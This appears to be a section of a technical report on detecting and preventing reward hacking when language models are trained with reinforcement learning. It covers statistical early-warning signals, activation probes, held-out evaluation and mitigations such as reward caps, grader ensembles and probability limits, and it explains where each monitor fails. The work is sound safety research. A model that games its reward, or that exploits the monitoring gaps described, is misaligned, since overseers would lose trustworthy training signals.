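Three units before the crossover, the exploit has raised the variance by only 4%. Detecting that increase at two standard errors takes about 5,000 responses, and a sample that large already contains about 12 exploits. Detecting the rise in skewness takes only about 1,100 responses, provided the rewards would otherwise be symmetrical. Counting exploits works better for anyone who can recognise them. Variance and skewness are more useful when nobody knows what the exploit looks like, because an unexplained rise in either is a reason to read the top-scoring responses.

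Variance also gives false alarms. In the three-route example, it rises from 0.09 at λ = 0 to 0.25 near λ = 2.2, where genuine solutions overtake ordinary responses and the exploit is still negligible. Variance also misses an exploit that earns exactly as much as honest work, because Δ is then zero and the takeover adds nothing to either moment.

### Extrapolating the exploit's share

If Δ is known, one measurement of the log-odds is enough to estimate the distance to the crossover, which is −(log-odds)/Δ in units of λ. With k exploits in the sample, the standard error of the log-odds is about 1/√k. For Δ = 2, ten exploits give the distance with a standard error of about 0.16 units of λ. Finding ten exploits takes about 4,000 responses three units before the crossover, 560 at two units and 84 at one.

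If Δ is unknown, the developer can measure the exploit's log-odds at two optimisation strengths and extend the line through them to zero. With 4,000 responses sampled three units before the crossover and another 4,000 sampled two units before it, the estimated remaining distance is 2.0 units, with a standard error of 0.37. The line is straight if rewards are spread in the same way around each route's mean. If the exploit's scores vary more than those of genuine responses, its log-odds rise at an increasing rate and the crossover comes sooner than estimated.

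Developers usually track training steps instead of λ, and extrapolating the log-odds in a straight line can then be badly wrong. Under the policy-gradient equation for two routes, the log-odds rise very slowly while the exploit's share q is small, but 1/q falls at a nearly constant rate of 2Δ. For example, with Δ = 1, an exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches 0.2% after 250 units of time and one half after another 256. At the 0.2% point, extrapolating the log-odds linearly would predict about 2,250 more units to reach one half, while extrapolating 1/q would predict 250. A developer who doesn't know which quantity changes linearly should fit both and act on the earlier predicted date.

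Confirming that the share of exploits has doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 12,500 responses at each point. A run with 256 responses per step generates that many in 49 steps, so a detector that labels every training response needs no extra sampling. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest responses hides the early part of the trend. At a true share of 0.25%, fewer than one flag in five would be correct, even if the detector caught 90% of exploits. Subtracting the detector's false-positive rate, measured on responses known to be honest, partly corrects for this.

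EleutherAI tested whether a trend can give warning while exploits are still rare. Its researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits without any reasoning text, let the copy write reasoning, and used the opening words of that reasoning as prompts for the model under study. They then corrected for how unlikely those words were, as in the importance sampling described earlier. The estimated rates were far too low at first. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 × 10⁻⁹, while the measured rate was 0.03%. The slope of the estimates was more informative. When calculated from checkpoints up to about step 5, it had a 90% chance of being steeper for a type of exploit that later exceeded 10% than for one that didn't. With checkpoints up to about step 14, it was steeper for every type that later exceeded 10% than for any that didn't. The measured rate was then still below 1%, and it passed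 10% only between steps 44 and 76.

This signal came before widespread exploitation, but the test was easy. It covered 16 cases, and eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had no training on exploits. The training was also supervised fine-tuning, where the share of exploits in the data is fixed, so nobody has yet shown that the slope gives warning in reinforcement learning. The result depended heavily on the opening words. When these were reasoning written by a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the signal predicted exploitation no better than chance.

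### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists look for a more general signal that requires no knowledge of what the new state will be. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, describe a system as a ball in a valley. As some outside condition changes, the valley becomes flatter, and the ball takes longer to return after each small push. This is critical slowing down. Let a be the correlation between one deviation from equilibrium and the next. If random pushes have variance s², the deviations have variance

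s² / (1 − a²).

When a rises from 0.5 to 0.9, this variance roughly quadruples, and it grows without limit as a approaches 1. Rising autocorrelation and variance are therefore signs that the valley is about to disappear. Near the threshold, a system may also flicker between its two states.

The theory applies when the valley holding the system flattens. A first-order transition instead occurs when two valleys are equally deep, as Hagstrom and Levin (2021) point out in *Phase Transitions and the Theory of Early Warning Indicators for Critical Transitions*. The valley holding the system keeps its shape, so recovery times stay finite and there is no warning of the change. Recovery slows down only if the system stays in the old valley until that valley disappears, at the spinodal point.

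Slower recovery is an even weaker warning sign in the report's earlier examples. In the Gaussian example, if a policy cannot mix routes, the genuine peak of its objective has curvature β, which is 1 at the crossover and 0.5 where the peak disappears. Recovery from a small disturbance would take at most twice as long, because the peak ends at a corner instead of flattening out. If a policy can mix routes, the policy-gradient equation with a KL penalty gives a recovery rate of 2q(1 − q)β near the tilted share. With Δ = 1 and an exploit that starts at 1%, this rate rises from 0.05 at β = 1 to 0.11 at the crossover. The policy recovers faster as the switch approaches, so an alarm for slower recovery would not go off.

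Switches caused by chance are harder still to predict. Before a policy first samples an exploit, its rewards contain no trace of that exploit. Scheffer and colleagues note that a sudden outside force can shift a system without any threshold nearby. For switches set off by random noise, *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching* (Titus, Gelbaum and Watson, 2019) proposes watching for faster fluctuations instead. That could help if the noise moves the policy gradually towards the exploit, but not if a single lucky sample introduces it.

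False alarms are also common. Scheffer and colleagues say the same signals can precede a harmless, gradual change, and Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, conclude that slowing down and abrupt shifts can each occur without the other. Hagstrom and Levin trace part of the high false-positive rate to the prosecutor's fallacy. Researchers choose a threshold by studying systems they already know collapsed, so they never learn how often healthy systems cross it.

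The record in other fields is also mixed. Scheffer and colleagues cited epileptic seizures as a case where variance rises beforehand, but *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019) found no such warning sign. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about honey bee colony collapse.

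### What a training dashboard detects

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) recommends five measurements said to give 30 to 100 steps' warning before the reward visibly breaks. They are the entropy of the policy's token choices, the mean and spread of the reward, KL divergence from the reference, the gradient norm, and the rate of badly formatted outputs. As starting points, Verma suggests intervening when entropy stays below 0.10 for about ten steps, keeping KL divergence below about 0.5, and clipping the gradient norm at 1.0.

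Most of these warnings concern what Verma calls entropy collapse, in which the responses to a prompt become identical and learning stops, rather than reward hacking. During reward hacking, the proxy reward usually stays high or rises. For hacking by repetition, Verma lists a flat or rising reward, rising KL divergence, nonsensical text and a falling score from a separate judge, all within steps 50 to 150. Verma presents the rise in KL divergence as accompanying the hack, and gives no measurement showing that it comes first.

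A fall in the reward's spread can be a late or false warning of an exploit. Verma treats a fall towards zero as a warning, because a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a group of responses with equal scores. By the variance formula, however, an exploit that scores higher than legitimate responses should first increase the spread, which shrinks only once most responses use the exploit. On a pass-or-fail task, the spread also shrinks as the model masters the task.

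A limit on KL divergence has a similar weakness if it applies to whole responses. In the three-route example, raising the probability of genuine solutions from 10% to 90% produces a KL divergence of about 1.8 nats, which would exceed a limit of 0.5. Raising the probability of the exploit from one in ten million to 1% produces only about 0.1 nats and would stay within the limit.

Entropy produced false alarms in Verma's own experiments. In one run of a search agent, entropy drifted down from about 0.73 towards 0.64 while accuracy on two sets of simple questions improved by 5.6 and 8.4 percentage points. Some runs with a different model had low entropy because they were learning productively. Verma advises reading entropy together with a validation score.

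In four failed runs of the search agent, one behavioural measurement, the number of turns per task, rose sharply about 15 steps before the reward fell. Verma suggests an alarm at 1.5 times the usual number. But those runs failed because a new way of combining reward components did not work, so they are weak evidence about hacking. The lead times also come from runs that Verma already knew had gone wrong, which is the selection problem that Hagstrom and Levin describe. To learn the false-alarm rate, someone would have to apply the same thresholds to every run, including the healthy ones.

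### Update directions and hidden states

Other proposed signals come from inside the model. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, compared a clean training run with one that learned to use a loophole in mathematics problems. For each weight matrix in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, they took the total change since the start of training and found the single output direction that accounted for most of it. They compared this direction at steps 20 and 80, on a similarity scale where 1 means the same direction. The average similarity was about 0.8 in the clean run and about 0.2 lower in the hacking run, where some layers fell below 0.1.

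This is not evidence of early warning, because the second measurement came after the exploit had taken over. In ordinary training with the loophole, the proxy reward approached its ceiling of about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. Comparing steps 10 and 20 might show whether the direction changes earlier. The test would also need many clean runs, because the direction could also change when a model discovers a better honest method. Developers normally have no clean version of the current run to use as a baseline.

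In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) compared the hidden states, the vectors a model computes as it processes text, of responses that exploited the reward model and normal responses. For each of 100 prompts, they sorted responses by hand into eight of each kind. They passed these through Llama-3-8B-Instruct and averaged the last layer's vectors over each response. The average similarity was 0.67 between two exploiting responses, 0.75 between two normal ones, and 0.45 between an exploiting response and a normal one.

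These differences were bound to coincide with hacking, because a person had already identified the exploits. They may also reflect obvious features of the text. In one case from the same work, the reward model had learned to favour apologies and the policy apologised persistently, which a word count would detect. Huang and colleagues also found that the vectors for a fixed response changed considerably over training, so a detector fitted at the start could later raise false alarms merely because the model had changed.

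Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained a detector on the internal activations of two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on ordinary data and one on examples of reward hacking. They tested it on versions whose training data contained 5 to 90% hacking examples. Measured against GPT-4o's judgments, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was between 0.76 and 0.95 on these mixtures. The only early warning it gives is that it can flag a response before the model finishes writing it. The signal was strongest near the start of the reasoning in Llama and near the end in Qwen.

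Such a detector could still supply the exploit counts that extrapolation needs, if its false-alarm rate is well below the share of exploits. Wu and Tang track a related signal, a "shortcut" direction in the model's activations, throughout training. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another, the Cluster Separation Index, which flags extreme outliers among internal representations as early signs of hacking. An outlier score does not require examples of the exploit, but it can also flag unusual legitimate solutions.

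### Comparing the proxy reward with a held-out score

The most direct evidence of hacking is a proxy reward that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. This happened with Verma's search agent. Its reward was the sum of points for correct answers, well-supported text and efficient searching, and it could earn the last two without answering correctly. Around step 500, its average accuracy on held-out questions was 26.8%. By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50 and accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. The training score did not collapse until step 1,302.

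Held-out accuracy therefore gave about 300 steps' warning of the collapse but no warning of the hacking, because the hacking caused the fall in accuracy. Verma places the divergence at step 1,302, although these figures show it had begun by step 1,000. More frequent evaluation would have dated the divergence more precisely.

The size of the evaluation matters as much as its frequency. A fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is only 0.7 standard errors if each evaluation has 36 questions, but 2.6 with 500 questions and 3.7 with 1,000. Frequent checks also create false alarms. If a developer makes 20 independent checks and reacts to any fall of two standard errors, a run with no real decline has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold of three standard errors, the chance is under 3%.

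A held-out judge must also not be vulnerable to the same exploit. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the policy's invented refusals raised the gold judge's score as well, so the two curves never diverged. The survey mentions Evaluator Stress Tests as a possible supplement. These tests make controlled changes to the policy's outputs during training. If a change that should not affect quality alters the score, the grader may be rewarding something other than quality.

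### A monitoring routine

A practical routine counts known exploits and searches for unknown ones. The thresholds below assume 256 responses per step and come mainly from the calculations above, not from trials on real runs. A developer should therefore first apply them to the logs of several healthy runs and count the false alarms.

Before training, the developer measures the detector's error rate on honest responses, sets aside 1,000 held-out questions and keeps a copy of the original policy. During training, the detector labels every response. Every 50 steps, an independent judge scores the policy's answers to the held-out questions and a random sample of 300 responses that the grader accepted. If the judge rejects none of the 300, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted responses are bad. Someone also reads the 20 responses with the highest proxy reward.

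| Measurement | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed uses of one exploit | 10 in the last 50 steps | Measure its reward advantage and start extrapolating |
| Forecast from log-odds or 1/q | Either one puts the exploit at 50% within 100 steps | Save a checkpoint and pause |
| Exploit's share, corrected for detector errors | 1% over the last 10 steps (about 26 responses) | Pause automatically |
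| Held-out accuracy, while proxy reward rises | Down two standard errors | Read more responses and repeat the evaluation |
| Held-out accuracy, while proxy reward rises | Down three standard errors | Pause and audit the grader |
| Variance or skewness of reward | Variance up by half, or skewness up by 0.5, over 50 steps | Read the top 100 responses |
| Entropy | Below 0.10 for 10 steps | Check for collapse, and treat it as hacking only if other signals agree |

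Even a 1% limit leaves little time to react. In the earlier policy-gradient calculation, an exploit that starts at 0.1% and would reach 50% at step 90 passes 1% only about ten steps before that, which is too late for a person to notice the rise on a graph and decide what to do. If a *SimHack* simulation done before the run predicts an early onset, the developer should shorten the 50-step interval accordingly.

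The developer should also record every share separately for each prompt, because an average across prompts can hide a switch on a few of them. If one prompt in a hundred has already switched completely, the developer can see what the exploit looks like in its responses before the other prompts reach their own crossovers.

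## Choosing measures that delay or prevent the switch

The crossover formula gives the optimisation strength at which an exploit overtakes honest work, λ* = log(p_G/p_H)/(r_H − r_G). A developer can raise λ* by shrinking the reward gap, or stop optimising before reaching it. A limit on how much any response's probability may grow differs from both because it holds at every λ. In the three-route example, with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the exploit overtakes genuine solutions at λ = 6.9 if nobody intervenes.

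### Capping the reward

A cap replaces every score above B with B. In the three-route example, a cap of 1.5 cuts the reward gap from 2 to 0.5 and moves the crossover to λ = 27.6. A cap of 1 makes the two rewards equal and removes the crossover, but it leaves the original ratio of one exploit to every million genuine solutions, which is harmless here. If the exploit had started half as common as genuine solutions, a third of the high-scoring responses would be exploits at every λ under the same cap.

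With a cap, the exploit also still earns a higher reward than failed attempts. On a prompt that the policy never solves, the exploit becomes more probable than failure at λ = 5.4 without a cap and at λ = 16.1 with a cap of 1.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested capping the reward in a method that steers a model as it writes. At each step, the method adds λ times a reward model's score to the log-probability of each candidate token. Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 prompts with λ from 0.5 to 2, and GPT-4 compared 300 of the answers with those of the unsteered model. Without a cap, there was no reward hacking at λ = 0.5. At higher values the reward kept rising, but the share of answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the originals fell below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5 raised that share, and capping it at 2 prevented hacking at every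 value of λ tested.

The cap's effect on average reward depended on the method. With a related technique that uses a trained value function, the cap lowered the average from 3.10 to 2.96, barely above the unsteered model's 2.95. With the token-scoring method, it raised the average slightly, from 3.26 to 3.29. These averages come from the reward model that guided the text, so a lower average means less optimisation but not necessarily lower quality. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to the cap treating excellent and acceptable responses alike.

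Their remedy sets a separate threshold for each prompt, equal to the average score of the resulting policy. Responses above the threshold earn B and those below earn nothing. They prove that this is the best bounded reward if the scores are the user's true utility. With flawed scores, it can backfire. In the three-route example, genuine solutions and the exploit both earn B as long as λB is below 15.3, and nearly all responses are genuine. Above 15.3, the threshold exceeds 1, so genuine solutions earn nothing, and the policy jumps to 31% exploits and 62% failed attempts. With B = 3, this happens at λ = 5.1, earlier than under the original reward. Their main experiments use a smoother version, which would make the jump less abrupt.

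### Pessimism and ensembles

A pessimistic reward gives a lower score to responses whose quality is uncertain, in the hope that exploits are among them. One way to measure uncertainty is to use several graders. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

Suppose all three graders give genuine solutions a score of 1, but two give the exploit 3 and one gives it 0. Using the mean gives the exploit a score of 2 and moves the crossover to λ = 13.8. Subtracting a quarter of the variance from the mean lowers the exploit's score to 1.5 and moves the crossover to 27.6. Using the lowest score gives the exploit 0, so it never overtakes the genuine solutions. If all three graders make the same mistake and give the exploit 3, every rule leaves the crossover at 6.9.

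Shared mistakes are the main weakness of ensembles. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement cannot reveal an error common to all the judges. It cites experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation, especially when their members already differed before reward-model training, but shared errors survived. A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* by Wang and colleagues shows how quickly the benefit runs out. If the errors of m equally good graders have correlation η, the ensemble is worth

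m / [1 + η(m − 1)]

independent graders. At a correlation of 0.3, ten graders are worth 2.7, and no number of them is worth more than 3.3. The ensemble that Sahoo and colleagues used consisted of three copies of one 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on resampled data, a design likely to produce shared errors. Taking the lowest score also has a cost, because a single grader that fails to recognise an unusual solution can veto it.

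A single reward model can also give pessimistic scores. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) considers a reward that is linear in a vector of internal features h, with uncertain weights. The worst-case reward is then the estimate minus a constant times √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the features before reinforcement learning. This penalty grows as a response's features become less typical, but it stays small for an exploit with typical features. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that a pessimistic score can improve best-of-N in a setting it describes as simplified and unrealistic.

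Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, train the reward model against its own mistakes. They repeatedly draw 64 summaries, select the one that the current reward model prefers, and lower its score relative to a reference summary. The model must still predict the human preferences in its training data, which keeps it from marking everything down. A judge then compared the trained policies' summaries with human ones:

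| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% |

On summarisation, pessimism worked in place of the KL penalty but was hardly better, and using both made the summaries worse. On a film-review task with a known true reward, pessimism did better, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Both tests used small models. The method also learns only from mistakes that appear among its samples. An exploit with probability 10⁻⁷ has less than a one in 100,000 chance of appearing in a batch of 64, so the method would have to generalise to it from other errors.

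Another approach is to penalise exploits after they appear. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) have a language model periodically read training responses and write penalties for bad habits that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then applies the penalties to every response. In clinical counselling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered scores on outside benchmarks, while the penalties allowed longer training and better results. The gains held even after Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had found. In the three-route example, a penalty of 1 would double the crossover to 13.8, and a penalty of 2 would remove it. The method fails if the language model misses the exploit, or if the policy moves to new exploits faster than the language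 model writes penalties for them.

### Limiting how much a probability can grow

If no response may become more than M times as likely as under the reference policy, an exploit's share of responses cannot exceed M × p_H, whatever its reward. With M = 100, the exploit in the three-route example stays below 0.001%. Such a limit also keeps the KL divergence below log 100, or 4.6 nats, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats alone would let the exploit reach 32%. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) states more generally that a KL limit guarantees a low rate of hacking only if both the limit and the initial rate are small.

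The limit works even when the error is heavy-tailed. In the earlier power-law example, 0.02 nats was enough to raise the probability of errors above one million from 10⁻¹² to 0.001. With M = 100, the probability of such errors could not exceed 10⁻¹⁰.

Best-of-N has a limit of this kind, because it cannot make a response more than N times as likely, but the limit loosens as N grows. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) bound how much expected true reward best-of-N loses compared with a good alternative policy. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy, the loss is at most the sum of a term that shrinks as 1/N and a term that grows as √(Nε²), up to constants and logarithms. They also construct cases where the loss does grow as √(Nε²).

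Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence, which is half the reference average of (π/π₀ − 1)². The optimum is

π(y) = π₀(y) max[0, (r(y) − τ)/β],

where the constant τ makes the probabilities sum to one. Probability now grows linearly with reward instead of exponentially. For rewards between 0 and R, it grows by a factor of at most about R/β when β is small, whereas a tilt allows a factor of up to exp(R/β). In the three-route example, β = 0.1 makes almost every response genuine and leaves the exploit at about three in a million. The exploit does not catch up until β falls to 4 × 10⁻⁷. Zhang and colleagues place this penalty in a wider family, based on Rényi divergences, that reweights responses by a truncated power of the reward.

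Huang and colleagues implement the χ² penalty by drawing samples and accepting each with a probability that depends on its reward. They compared this method with best-of-N at N = 8,192, using Phi-3-Mini on school mathematics. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6%, while the χ² method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the χ² method by 12.4%. The comparison favours the χ² method because they chose its best β but kept N fixed.

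Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by measuring win rate, the chance that a response beats one from the reference policy. They define error as how often the proxy and true rewards disagree about which of two reference responses is better. Under these measures, no method that only samples and scores responses can beat a well-tuned best-of-N by more than a logarithmic factor. The conclusions differ because a rare but enormous loss can greatly lower the average reward, yet counts as only one defeat in the win rate.

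Best-of-N still leads to reward hacking when N is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose a variant that limits selection strength with a separate parameter, M. It draws N responses, keeps the N/M with the highest scores and returns one of them at random, which approximates threshold conditioning at a fixed quantile. Their bound on the loss contains a term proportional to M times the error and a sampling term that shrinks as 1/N, so drawing more samples no longer weakens the guarantee. In the three-route example, ordinary best-of-N selects the exploit half the time at N = 6.9 million. With M = 100, the variant selects it with a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 at any N.

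M has to be chosen carefully because the limit restricts rare good responses as much as rare bad ones. If the policy solves a problem only 0.1% of the time, M = 100 keeps genuine solutions at or below 10%. M therefore has to be at least about 1/p_G and far below 1/p_H, which is impossible if the exploit is as common as genuine solutions. A strict limit is also harder to use in training when responses are long, because a 1,000-token answer becomes about 21,000 times as likely if each token's probability rises by a relative 1%.

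### Three measures on the same example

The table shows a cap, an ensemble and a probability limit applied to the three-route example. The ensemble is the one described above, in which the exploit fools two of the three graders.

| Measure | Crossover with genuine solutions | Exploit's share at λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 99.8% |
| Cap of 1.5 | 27.6 | 0.01% |
| Cap of 1 | None | 0.0001% |
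| Mean of three graders | 13.8 | 2.2% |
| Lowest of three graders | None | Under 0.0001% |
| Growth limited to 100 times | None | 0.001% |

In every row, genuine solutions still overtake failed attempts at λ = 2.2, so the measures have no drawback here. This is partly because all genuine solutions have the same reward. If some were better than others and scored above the cap, capping would remove the incentive to prefer them.

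### Stopping before the crossover

Stopping early reduces the amount of optimisation without moving the crossover. In the three-route example, stopping at λ = 4 gives 86% genuine solutions and 0.3% exploits. Continuing to λ = 5 would add 7 percentage points of genuine solutions but raise the exploit's share to 2%.

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, estimates the stopping point for best-of-N and similar methods from labelled samples:

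1. Draw responses from the reference policy and record a proxy score and a true score for each.
2. Replace each proxy score with its rank u, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
3. For a given N, average the true score multiplied by (1 + N log u) u^(N−1). This average is the rate at which expected true reward changes with N.
4. Search for the N at which the average is zero, and round it to a whole number.

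Suppose true reward equals u up to u = 0.95 and is zero above that. The expected true reward is then 0.95^(N+1) × N/(N + 1), which peaks at N = 3.9. At N = 4 it is 0.62, compared with 0.45 at N = 1 and 0.39 at N = 16.

For soft best-of-N, the search is instead for the λ at which true reward and proxy rank have zero covariance. In the experiment with an artificial mismatch in the top 5% of responses, Khalaf and colleagues found that a tuned λ raised true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. Tuning recovered the peak of the measured curve when hacking appeared. The best setting was no optimisation in cases where the proxy always opposed the true reward.

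The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to use on every response, because the calibration happens only once. But the result depends on the sample. A set of 12,600 responses has about a 0.1% chance of containing the exploit from the three-route example. Without it, HedgeTune would find that true reward keeps rising with N and would set no limit. A zero can also mark a low point or one of several peaks, so it is safer to plot the whole curve.

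Developers seldom know λ during training, so they have to use evaluations to decide when to stop. *EvalStop* (2026) automatically ends runs when their scores on downstream tests indicate over-optimisation. In a simulated mix of healthy and hacking runs, 98% of its alarms were correct and its false-positive rate was 1.5%. It also cut wasted computing by 22% on mixes dominated by this kind of training. Of two simpler methods, stopping every run at a fixed point raised far too many false alarms, and waiting for the training loss to level off caught only about half as many hacking runs. Real training logs may be less orderly than the simulation.

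### Measures that also act on discovery

If the reward already favours an exploit that the policy rarely samples, raising the crossover may not help. The outcome then depends on the exploit's exposure and how far its reward exceeds the average.

Capping rewards does little to stop GRPO from reinforcing a newly discovered exploit. In a group with seven failed attempts and one exploit, the exploit's rescaled advantage is 2.6 whether it scores 3 or a capped 1. Equalising rewards may not prevent the switch either, since Li and colleagues saw a shared wrong answer spread across prompts without any reward advantage. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses a penalty that counters this kind of drift by pulling the odds between two accepted responses back towards their reference value. If training pushes the log-odds at a constant rate, the drift settles where the penalty balances that push, so a stronger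 penalty leaves a smaller drift. The penalty doesn't remove the exploit, since it only preserves the exploit's initial share.

Stricter grading helps with both problems. If three independent graders each accept an exploit 60% of the time, requiring all three to accept it cuts its acceptance rate to 22% and reduces its exposure by the same factor of 2.8. If each grader accepts 97% of correct answers, all three accept 91% of them. The penalties that Baldo and colleagues add during training also reduce acceptance of the exploit, but only after it has appeared.

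A probability limit would restrict how often the policy produces an exploit, even after finding it, if the limit applied to whole responses and was always set relative to the original policy. PPO's clipping rule instead compares each token's probability with its probability under a recent policy, so small permitted changes can add up over many updates.

Deng and colleagues' method, trusted-direction projection, restricts each gradient update to a set of directions taken from clean training. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, it delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. It needs a clean reference for those directions, and it could block a legitimate method that requires a direction outside that set. Changing the order of the prompts, as in the *SimHack* experiments, can delay the switch without changing the reward, so it is easy to combine with stricter grading.
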